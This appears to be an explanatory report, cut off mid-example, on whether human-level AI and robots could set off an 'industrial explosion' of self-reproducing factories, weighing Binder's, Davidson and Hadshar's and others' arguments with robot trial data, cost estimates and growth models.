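# Industrial explosion: how fast human-level AI and robots could expand physical production

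## What the argument claims

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-sustaining growth in physical production, in which machines and robots build more machines and robots. A small group of researchers argues that this could happen once artificial intelligence reaches human level, meaning that it can do people's cognitive work about as well as capable people can, but no better. In their account, the output of mines, factories and power plants would then double in a year or two, compared with decades at present.

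A manufacturer who keeps buying machines soon has more than the workforce can run, and factories can't produce more workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) treats this as the main difference between the present economy and an automated one. Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots and computers can do this work, factories can produce workers too. Owners can then reinvest output in both factories and workers, and growth compounds.

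Physical capital means the lasting goods used in production, such as factories, machines, power plants, robots and data centres. A stock K with a continuous yearly growth rate g becomes K·e^(gt) after t years, so it doubles every 0.69/g years. It doubles in one year if g is 0.69 and in 23 years if g is 0.03.

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy's capital can grow if its owners reinvest all output. Suppose 100 machines can build 75 more like themselves in a year, 5 wear out, and each new machine starts work at once. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.70 a year and doubles in about twelve months. If the owners sell half of the new machines for other uses, the rate drops to 0.325 and doubling takes a little over two years. The same logic applies to a real economy, in which hundreds of industries supply one another.

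### The premises

The full argument needs five premises.

1. AI that does human cognitive work can also run machines and robots, and can do so cheaply.
2. With labour no longer scarce, physical capital can reproduce itself in a year or two.
3. Today's economy can turn to that kind of growth within years.
4. Build times, raw materials and the tasks left to people do not hold the rate far below what premise 2 allows.
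5. Owners and governments fund the build-out and permit it.

Under Premise 1, Binder assumes no superhuman AI and no new technology except working robots that can replace people throughout industry. This is cautious in most respects, but the exception is large. In a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the opening post of his technical series on the subject, he says he takes the research needed to create AI and robot workers as already done, with computing needs comparable to the human brain's.

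Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, heavy in machinery, metals and construction. The United States is far from that mix, with too many services and consumer goods and too little mining and heavy manufacturing. The first doubling could therefore be slow even if premise 2 is true. Binder expects a slow first doubling, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* is about the several years that changing the mix would take.

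*Part 1* concludes from its figures that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. This goes a little too far, because an economist could grant full automation and still doubt that construction can keep pace (premise 4) or that governments would allow it (premise 5). But full automation is the main point of disagreement. Most forecasts of a few extra points of growth assume that AI takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people, so they are not estimates of growth under full automation.

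Premise 5 is a prediction about choices, so data on industrial inputs can't support it. Binder's case for it rests on competition. If one American state's regulations keep the robots out, the build-out moves to a neighboring state, and a country that abstains risks facing a rival with a vastly larger industrial base. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood." The objection seems fair, because the calculations address premises 2, 3 and 4 and assume premise 1.

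A separate claim, often made alongside these five, is that the growth rate would itself rise. The premises alone imply exponential growth at a roughly constant rate, with each doubling taking as long as the one before. If experience also makes robots cheaper to build, each generation can copy itself faster than the last, and doubling times shrink. Someone who rejects this additional claim can still believe in an industrial explosion, since annual doubling for ten years multiplies output about a thousandfold.

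### What it is distinct from

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses it under a separate heading from the industrial explosion, with a "technology explosion" between the two. An intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion could each happen without the other. Binder's calculation includes no self-improving AI, and an intelligence explosion could in principle take place in data centres while factories changed little.

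Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect both an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion, with the industrial one starting later and running more slowly at first. They expect it to start later because cognitive work should be easier to automate than physical work. Cognitive tasks are less varied, particularly in AI research. Documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings show how people do them, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Cognitive work also happens entirely on computers, so it avoids the frictions of the physical world.

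The case for a slower pace has two parts. The first compares rates of improvement. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the doubling time for robot technology is perhaps one to four years. The robot range is uncertain because it relies on Goldman Sachs figures for falling robot costs, which changed a good deal from one forecast to the next. The second part, which is stronger, concerns delay. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it is trained, but a company that has perfected a humanoid robot still needs years to make millions of them. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

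The industrial loop may be more dependable than the software loop, even though it is slower. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, who both work at Forethought, argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Binder's assumptions suggest one reason. A second factory can be built from the first one's plans without any new discoveries, while better AI requires discoveries, which may get harder to make. The two loops are also connected, because a growing industry supplies the chips and electricity that AI research uses.

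An industrial explosion also differs from a one-off jump in output. If better management doubled what every factory produced and nothing else changed, output would rise to a new level and growth would return to its old pace. Conversion, the switching of existing plants and workers from one product to another, can cause such a jump. A car maker that switches its lines to making robots may raise robot output very quickly, as American industry did with weapons after 1941, but once the existing car plants have been converted, making more robots requires building more plants.

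Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) could differ greatly from growth in physical output, because GDP weights quantities by their prices and an industrial explosion would change those prices drastically. Suppose the machine industry makes ten times as many machines and the price of each falls by nine-tenths. Its output has grown tenfold at the old prices but not at all at the new ones, and both figures are correct. Services that people insist on getting from other people would also become more expensive relative to goods, and would take up a larger share of measured GDP however fast the factories multiplied. Binder therefore counts physical output, arguing that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built.

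That choice also has a drawback, because tonnes of steel and numbers of robots can't be added into a single total. *Part 2* uses energy production as the best stand-in for the size of the whole economy. This is a demanding measure because energy production is slow to scale, and the number of robots would double many times before electricity production doubled once.

### Where the idea came from

The argument uses mathematics from John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute the maximum rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can expand. *Part 1* cites his 1945 paper. For a given set of production methods, there is one highest growth rate and one set of proportions among industries that sustains it, with every industry growing at the same pace. The self-reproduction rate is also called the von Neumann growth rate. The data came from the economist Wassily Leontief, who in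 the 1930s developed the input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. In 1945 he used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machine workers to a textbook growth model. In the simplest version, output is Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, where A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital and M is ordinary computers. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. While computers are expensive, U stays at zero and the human population limits the supply of labour. Once computers are cheap enough, investors add machine workers as fast as demand requires. With parameters Hanson considered conservative, growth speeds up about tenfold.

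*Part 1* lists this result among the estimates that agree with its own. The numbers do agree, but the growth comes from different places. In Hanson's model the steady rate after the change is

(a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ),

where a is the yearly rate of improvement in general technology and p the yearly rate at which computers get cheaper. Set both to zero, as Binder in effect does, and steady growth is zero. The reason is that Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so that doubling every input less than doubles output. Binder assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and growth can then continue with technology frozen. Hanson also let new capital start work instantly and never wear out, two simplifications that Binder drops. Diminishing returns to everything a factory can make usually stand for something it cannot make, such as land or good ore. The gap between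 the two models therefore turns largely on premise 4.

Carl Shulman described a sequence of events in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his account, software improves first, because a better program can run at once on every existing chip. AI then takes over equipment it can control remotely. It directs people through phones and headsets so that they can do skilled manual work, car makers switch to making robots, and eventually robots and factories build copies of themselves. Shulman's AI is far beyond human level by that stage, so his timetable does not apply to the human-level case in this report, though the sequence might. A year later he answered objections to the speed of doubling in Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

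The phrase "industrial explosion" appears in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), where the explosion follows after superintelligence solves robotics. Davidson and Hadshar wrote a research note on the idea in May 2025, which they call rough, and they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Binder's series and his August 2026 essay supplied the detailed calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods adapt to cheap labour, which raises the rate of expansion further.

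These last works are not fully independent of each other. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for one of their two methods of estimating the doubling time, and Binder builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work and thanks Davidson for comments. Their agreement on a doubling time of about a year is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent works would be.

### Three stages, and how far human-level AI reaches

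Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch each task, advise them in real time and redesign the flow of a whole plant. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the possible gain at about tenfold, which they get by multiplying a factor of two for better individual workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs, then rounding. The factor for individual workers comes from studies in which the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the factor for firms comes from the gap between ordinary and top companies.

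Tenfold looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that part of the gap between firms reflects better equipment, which advice alone cannot supply. Shulman reached a similar five- to tenfold figure for typical workers worldwide, but called it naive because it leaves out the time needed to build tools for them. Whatever its size, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

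In the second stage, robots and other AI-directed machines take over physical work until, collectively, they can do every task involved in making more of themselves. This production is spread across a network of factories, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many early robots may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but purpose-built designs would gradually replace them.

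In the third stage, very small machines quickly build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to make; bacteria, for example, multiply faster than larger organisms. Davidson and Hadshar infer from the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

Human-level AI could reach the first stage almost by definition, because that stage requires only cognitive work and willing people, although part of the tenfold gain assumes that coaching can make workers better than today's best. It could reach the second stage if premise 1 holds. Davidson and Hadshar envisage robots that eventually outperform the best manual labourers at everything, but self-copying industry needs only machines that do each necessary task well enough at a tolerable cost. The third stage depends on a technology that nobody has. Large numbers of human-level AI researchers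 might invent it in time, as human researchers might, but the five premises don't imply that they would. Shulman thinks machines could in principle reproduce as fast as living things, but he notes that people dispute whether the chemistry would work in practice, and he prefers not to rely on it in his argument.

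## Whether human-level AI could do physical work, and at what cost

Premise 1 combines a claim about ability with a claim about price. Binder defends the claim about ability at length in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, where he argues that engineers would probably know what machines to build once AI could do every job that people do remotely.

### From remote work to running machines

Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. Others require real-time control or learning over months. Binder argues that an AI system that could do all remote jobs would have the skills to operate machinery. He compares it to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who is passable within a few hours and proficient within months.

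Experience with remote control suggests that the machinery is good enough for a lot of skilled work. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but their uses stayed narrow because they couldn't see or think. Engineers have to program every motion in advance, and this integration work costs several times as much as the arm. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a large new car assembly line can cost $10 million to $60 million and take years to build. An AI that could plan the motions and notice when something goes wrong would remove much of the engineering without any change to the arms.

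The weak point in the inference is the phrase "every remote job," because driving a robot over a video link is a remote job. If the definition includes such work, premise 1 is nearly true by definition, and the only uncertainty is when such AI will arrive. Otherwise, the premise relies on the empirical claim that AI able to do office work could also control machines, which could be false. Binder grants that an AI might be able to program and do paperwork but not run machines, though he thinks this is unlikely given how the technology is developing.

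AI has so far advanced further in cognitive work than in physical work. AI systems produce original mathematical proofs and write most of the code at the companies that build them, as Binder himself notes, while humanoid robots mostly do simple factory jobs at a fraction of human speed. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work therefore doesn't yet imply that it will also run factories.

One reason for the gap is that large models capable of reasoning about a scene are too slow to adjust a grip from moment to moment. Developers now combine slow reasoning with fast low-level control, as in Physical Intelligence's π0, Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix. Practice is also easy to repeat, because a grasp takes only a second or two and a fleet of arms or a simulator can attempt vast numbers of them. The approach seems to be working. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who spent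 eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, published a list of manipulation tasks he judged beyond current systems. Within a few months, Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson's harder follow-up list was still undone when Binder wrote about it.

### How much of the work needs hands

Binder uses O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, to break down the labour in an economy that only builds more of itself. More than half of this labour either could be done remotely or would not be needed. Another 6 percent is operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines, and 8 percent is reading instruments, measuring parts and inspecting things. The remaining 33 percent requires movement and manual dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, 32 percent is outdoors, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair.

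These shares reflect how many people do a task, so a rare task gets a small share even if it is hard to automate. Installation, maintenance and repair make up only about 6 percent of all labour, but a factory that can't repair its machines soon stops. Repair also depends on hands more than other work does, because breakdowns differ from one another and the worker often has to reach into a cramped space and find a connector or bolt by touch. Binder is least sure about this work by touch. He also singles out wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a car or a machine. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the cables, but none routes a harness from end to end.

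He guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, robots would fail at a few percent of the tasks and do a larger share awkwardly. For construction, he considered grading each task from already demonstrated to truly hard, but did not do it. He makes a good point that designers of new plants could avoid many of the difficult jobs. They could lay cables where a machine can reach them, make parts that align on pins, and build equipment in modules that a robot pulls out and repairs on a bench. Existing plants, which today's economy relies on, would be harder to automate.

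### Dexterity, data and reliability

Rodney Brooks, an eminent roboticist, doubts that today's humanoids will learn dexterity. Human hands contain some 17,000 touch receptors, and current robots are not designed to reproduce that sense. Binder replies that people can do manual work without it. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable, and people with numb fingertips learn to guide their hands by eye. A machine also does not need to grip a hammer or a welding torch if an engineer can bolt the tool to its arm.

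The amputees are good evidence that a capable mind can do a great deal with crude hands. They are weaker evidence about speed, since Binder concedes that people who try ordinary tasks with closed fists or mittens manage most of them "slowly and clumsily." The question then becomes how much work each robot would do in an hour, rather than whether robots could do the work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. The milestone they are debating is more demanding than premise 1, because it requires an AI population that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten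 years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty.

Having a person control a robot remotely helps test its body separately from its AI. In a demonstration for a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used 1X's NEO humanoid to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Binder judges that robots of this kind can do a wide range of light chores, but slowly, and he has not seen them use power tools or dig. Remote control is clumsy, so these performances set only a lower limit on what the bodies could do under better control. They are consistent with both Binder's view that the bodies are adequate and Lee's view.

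Lee's stronger point is that a robot is not worth buying, however well it works on other days, if it goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down, whereas a human body lasts for decades in a wide range of conditions. He cites the sidewalk delivery robots that the company Starship was running on an American campus six years earlier. They seemed to work well and needed no breakthrough, yet they are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins held them back. Binder accepts that frequent breakdowns would be a practical barrier but regards building sturdier bodies as ordinary engineering, since manufacturers already sell industrial arms that lift 2,300 kg and survive in foundries. That reply is convincing for arms bolted to the floor, but makers of walking robots with batteries and dozens of joints have yet to build up a comparable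 record.

Scarce training data is mainly a problem for today's methods. Developers typically have people steer a robot through a task many times and then train a model to imitate them, which is slow and expensive. The resulting data covers household and tabletop work fairly well but includes few examples of tool use or heavy work. A comment under *Part 5* points out that better physics simulation could supply much of the missing data. Writing the simulation is largely a programming job, which AI may be good at before it reaches human level in everything. How much the shortage matters in the long run depends on what "human-level" includes. A person needs at most several thousand hours to master the hardest machine. If AI learned that efficiently, and developers copied the result to every robot, a shortage of recordings would be a small obstacle. But if AI matched people only on tasks for which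 it had seen enormous numbers of examples, the shortage could last for years.

The same distinction applies to tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the textbooks behind, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades. Cotra replies that AI firms will have trained systems on this know-how because it is valuable, or that the systems will be able to rediscover it by trial and error. The problem would also be easier in an industrial build-out than in Lee's thought experiment, because experienced workers would still be present at the start.

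Safety rules make robots more expensive to use around people. A conventional industrial robot can't detect a person in its path and doesn't stop, so manufacturers fence it into a cell and add emergency stops and light curtains, which detect anyone who crosses a line. A humanoid that has to balance can also fall on someone. Robots that share a workplace with people therefore have to slow down, keep their distance or be proven safe. These restrictions can loosen, at least for simple wheeled machines. Amazon's warehouse robots now move among workers after years behind fences. A plant with no people inside needs hardly any of these precautions, so the rules will probably add the most cost in the early years, when robots have to work in factories full of people.

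### What robots did in factories in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from car, electronics and clothing plants, mostly in China. Nearly all of it is companies' own figures from short trials.

Xiaomi put two humanoid robots to work fitting wheel nuts on its electric-car line in Beijing. Over three hours, they completed 90.2 percent of the work and kept up with a line that produces a car every 76 seconds, according to Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*. About 142 cars pass in that time, so if the percentage refers to cars, someone else had to finish the job on about 14 of them. Xiaomi's president described the robots as "more like the interns" than regular workers.

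In *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, Jacobs reports that UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, admits its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker. The company aims for 80 percent by 2027. The Walker S2 moves parts, stacks boxes and looks for defects, but a person has to change its hands between some tasks. An analyst quoted by Jacobs said that most humanoids in China were still in state-funded pilots and concept tests.

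Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a sewing-technology company, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and place them for sewing. The company told Xinhua that the robots separate the pieces correctly 97 percent of the time for one product category and one type of cloth (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). But a month earlier, Aitu's chief executive had told 潮新闻 (Tide News) that the robots worked at 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). The outlet's reporter watched one take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. The same article reports that humanoids at a Zeekr car plant went back to the laboratory for adjustment after training on the factory floor.

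Robots did much better with rigid parts at a fixed station. Xinhua reports that a G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 seconds for a worker. The company says that in a trial at an electronics manufacturer, another G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Even if that is accurate, the result is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 760. The trial also covered only one shift, and a buyer would need to know how often the robot breaks down over a year.

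These results are some way below what premise 1 needs, but they can't refute it because the controllers are also well below human level. Current robots can already beat people at repetitive work with rigid parts, but they are several times slower with cloth. This pattern fits Binder's expectation that factories will be easier to automate than repair work. It also suggests that assuming robots will match human speed on every task is optimistic for the early years.

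### What an hour of robot labour would cost

Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would do $262,800 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The $30,000 price assumes that robots are made from similar materials to cars and on the scale of the car industry. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, but in 2025 Benjamin Todd put the typical cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 (*How quickly could robots scale up?*).

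A robot's payback time in years is its price divided by the value of the work it does in a year, so assuming double the price or half the value doubles the payback time.

| Assumption | Value of work per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 robot, human speed, 24 hours a day | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| Same, at half human speed | $131,400 | 12 weeks |
| Same, but running 16 hours a day | $175,200 | 9 weeks |
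| Same, but costing $100,000 | $262,800 | 20 weeks |
| Half speed, 16 hours a day and $100,000 | $87,600 | 14 months |

Many manufacturers would still buy a machine that paid for itself in 14 months. Aitu estimates that its robot, at its present efficiency, would pay for itself in about 18 months in a country where wages are far below $30 an hour. Low wages lengthen the payback. Even Binder's ideal robot would take 30 weeks to pay for itself if it replaced a worker who costs $6 an hour.

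Running costs are a bigger problem, because a slow robot earns less to cover them. Todd assumes that a year's maintenance costs a third of the purchase price, which would extend the payback period from 14 months to 22. Having one supervisor at $30 an hour for every four robots adds another $7.50 to each robot's hourly cost. A robot that works as fast as a person can easily cover that, but one at 30 percent of human speed does only $9 worth of work an hour, most of which goes to paying the supervisor. For early robots, speed and the ability to work unsupervised therefore matter more than the purchase price.

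The computing needed to control a robot is much harder to price. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers four ways to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do tasks as well as a brain. Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. One of his methods, which counts the signals neurons send each other and allows for learning, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17.

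By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a robot that works nonstop needs one-thirtieth of a server, which costs about $14,000. This lengthens the payback period from six weeks to nearly nine. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the computing costs $140 and has almost no effect on the payback period. At the top, it costs $1.4 million and the payback period is five and a half years, roughly as long as such a server would stay in use.

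(In *Part 1* Binder says that a server pays for itself in about a week by replacing over a hundred workers. At $30 an hour his figures give nearly three weeks, but that hardly matters beside an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude.)

Todd estimated the cost of the AI from the prices that AI companies charge. He assumed that controlling a robot for an hour would take ten times as much text as a person can read or produce in that time, to allow for video and checking. At the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, that would cost about $10 an hour. Subtracting this from the $30 wage leaves $20 an hour, which would pay back the price of the robot in about nine weeks, the same as Carlsmith's central figure. The agreement is partly luck, since the tenfold allowance is a round number. Todd expects the cost of the AI to become negligible within six years if algorithms keep getting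 about three times as efficient each year. At $10 an hour, though, a robot working at 30 percent of human speed would do only $9 worth of work an hour, so it would lose a dollar an hour even without counting the price of the robot.

Brain comparisons also estimate how much hardware would be enough with good software, and the first human-level software might be far from efficient. On the other hand, most of a factory robot's movements are routine. Binder expects small programs to control the arms most of the time, with the most capable models used when something goes wrong. The average cost would then be well below that of running a brain's worth of computing full-time.

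Binder's 2026 essay says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. In his *Part 1* model, however, making robots and computing both ten times as costly raises the economy's doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current utilization. Even this tenfold case doesn't cover the top of Carlsmith's range for computing needs, which is a hundred times his central estimate. Premise 1 can therefore hold even if robot bodies are slow or expensive, but it would be in doubt if computing needs were near the top of that range and software did not improve.

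### People directed by AI

AI-directed human labour needs no robots. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate rests on three factors: 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who change jobs. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

For individual workers, Davidson and Hadshar use studies of how output varies among people in the same firm. In a study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation was a fifth of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9. If output follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average. A factor of two therefore assumes that coaching can raise the typical worker to the level of the very best, or slightly above it.

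For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on productivity differences to calculate that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. They chose two standard deviations instead of three to allow for differences in equipment. They cite no study for the final factor, for office workers, and say only that it "could easily be another 2X."

Multiplying the factors for workers and firms could count the same gain twice. Although studies of workers compare people within a firm, and so don't measure the same differences as studies of firms, a firm may be productive partly because it hires better people. The firms' factor would then already include some of the workers' factor. Cao and Cao (2025), in *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown*, find that measured productivity in Canada is strongly correlated with the income share of top earners.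 This is a reason to suspect an overlap, but the correlation doesn't measure its size.

The supply of machines also limits the gain. Steelworks and chemical plants already run around the clock, and twice as many workers around the same furnace would not produce twice as much steel. The effect can be roughly estimated with a textbook production function, Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6, where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is how well firms use both. If better and more numerous workers multiply L by four, firms triple A, and K stays fixed, output rises by 3 × 4^0.6, or about 7 times. If that tripling already includes the whole gain from better workers, L only doubles and output rises about 4.5 times. Both gains are large, but they are below the tenfold figure, which assumes that the factors are independent and that there are spare machines for everyone to use.

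Measured gains from better management are far smaller. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) reports a field experiment in large Indian textile firms, in which consultants spent months introducing standard practices for quality control, maintenance and stock-keeping in randomly chosen plants. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, compared with the 200 percent implied by a factor of three. An AI manager could do more than a visiting consultant, because it could watch every machine on every shift and would stay permanently. Still, these plants had a lot of room to improve because they had been badly managed, and good advice achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

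*Top productivity dynamics* (Amundsen and Poschke, 2026) also found that top firms tend to stay on top, using data on around 100,000 firms in Canada and a similar number in Europe. This is evidence both for and against the tenfold estimate. A lasting lead is unlikely to be luck or measurement error, so there is probably something worth copying. But the fact that the lead lasts also suggests that rivals can't easily copy it.

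Tenfold could be too low. Workers' output may have a fatter tail than the normal distribution, with a few workers many times more productive than the average, and AI might teach everyone their methods. The comparisons also come mostly from rich countries. A firm in a poor country that combined cheap labour with expert AI direction could gain much more, unless bad roads, unreliable power or weak institutions were holding it back. But for a rich country over a few years, a gain of a few times seems easier to defend than a tenfold one.

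Workers would also have to agree to take orders from an AI. Lee thinks that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out its instructions across a whole economy at least a decade before robots could replace them cheaply, but he doubts that they would put up with it. Higher pay might persuade many of them. Binder expects such workers to be most useful for the jobs that are hardest for robots, such as plugging in cables in the dark.

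The gain would still be a one-off. Suppose AI direction multiplies output by ten over five years. That is 3.3 doublings, or one every year and a half, and while it lasted it would look just like an industrial explosion. In the sixth year growth would fall back, because the workers would already be close to the best they could do and there would be no more office workers to move into physical work. The larger output could still matter a great deal, since it could pay for the first robots and the plants that build them.

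## How fast machines and factories could reproduce themselves

If machines can do people's work at an acceptable price, the speed of growth depends on how long a dollar's worth of equipment takes to produce another dollar's worth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two rough ways, and both give a doubling time of about a year. Binder calculates much the same figure from accounts for every American industry. The rough estimates come first here because they are easy to check and one of them relies on superhuman AI.

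### Two payback estimates

American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and value added of $2.6 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figures that Davidson and Hadshar use. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the goods and services it bought to make it. If manufacturers spent all of it on new plant, they would match their existing capital in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. (The essay prints these amounts in billions and the ratio upside down, with value added on top. Trillions must be right, since BEA data put all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion.)

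The doubling time equals the payback time of 2.1 years only if every new machine sits idle until the 2.1 years are up. If owners reinvest continuously, so that new machines help build the next ones, the stock grows at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. Wear slows this growth. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value each year and structures 2 to 4 percent, so a stock that is half equipment and half structures might lose 9 percent. That would reduce the growth rate to 0.39 a year and lengthen the doubling time to 1.8 years.

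Davidson and Hadshar use this method to conclude that the number of robots could double in "roughly 1 year or less." They assume that superhumanly smart and motivated AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. Human-level AI doesn't justify that reduction, and without it their ratio gives a doubling time of about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If robots cost as much as the people they replaced, only about $1.3 trillion a year would be left to reinvest, and the payback time would be over four years. They expect robots to cost less than that, and they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the remaining cost. This is plausible, but in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, round-the-clock shifts raise the growth rate by only about 40 percent.

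The other rough estimate is the time a robot needs to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a robot would earn six times that, or $240,000. It would work three times the hours, and they assume AI would direct it as well as the most productive people direct themselves, which they count as doubling what it earns per hour. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months, or in ten if it had only an average worker's skill.

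Doubling the number of robots would take longer than five months, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of factories has to double in one year, that year's robots must cover the full cost of the new factories, which is ten times the usual charge. Doubling over two years would make it five times. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it in a year or two, if anyone could do it at all. These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it because they assume that half of a robot's cost today is for human thinking, which AI would supply almost free. They give no source for that share, and they trust this method less than the manufacturing ratio.

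A wage is also a poor guide to what each robot would be worth once there were many of them. Employers pay $40,000 because labour is scarce. If every factory had all the labour it could use, another robot would add little, and growth would depend on how fast people or machines could build factories.

Davidson and Hadshar cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, because each has doubled in number about every two years while demand was strong. But these products were small relative to the economy that supplied their steel, electricity and machine tools, and an economy that doubles as a whole has no larger economy to supply it.

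### From one industry to the whole economy

Manufacturing has the same difficulty as solar panels, on a larger scale. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and freight, and construction firms put up their buildings. The $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that supply manufacturers, which would have to double too. Some of these need far more capital than a factory for the same output. American electricity producers, for example, have about $7.60 of capital for every dollar of yearly output. But many manufacturers make food, clothing or medicines, and an economy devoted to building machines would need less of those. The ratio of 2.1 could therefore be too high or too low.

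An input-output table makes it possible to count all the suppliers. A year's output of any good must cover what industries use up in making other goods, the replacement of worn-out capital, new capital, household consumption and exports. For all goods together, *Part 1* writes this as

x = A·x + D·x + B·(dx/dt) + c + e

where x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Each entry in the table A is the amount of one good that an industry uses up per dollar of its own output, such as the steel in a car. Each entry in B is the amount of a capital good that the industry must have in place for each dollar of yearly output, such as the presses in a car plant. D is the yearly replacement of that capital, c is consumption and e is exports.

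Growth is fastest when c and e are zero. Every industry then grows at the same rate g, so dx/dt equals g·x and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)·x = g·B·x

where I·x is simply x. The left side is what industries have left over after they replace the inputs and capital they used up. The right side is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. In a connected economy, only one value of g balances the two sides with every industry's output above zero, and that value is the self-reproduction rate.

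An economy with only two goods, machines and steel, can be solved by hand. Suppose labour is free and each machine takes 2 tonnes of steel to make. A workshop needs one installed machine for each machine it makes per year, and a steelworks needs half a machine for each tonne it makes per year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Let m be the yearly output of machines and s the yearly output of steel in tonnes.

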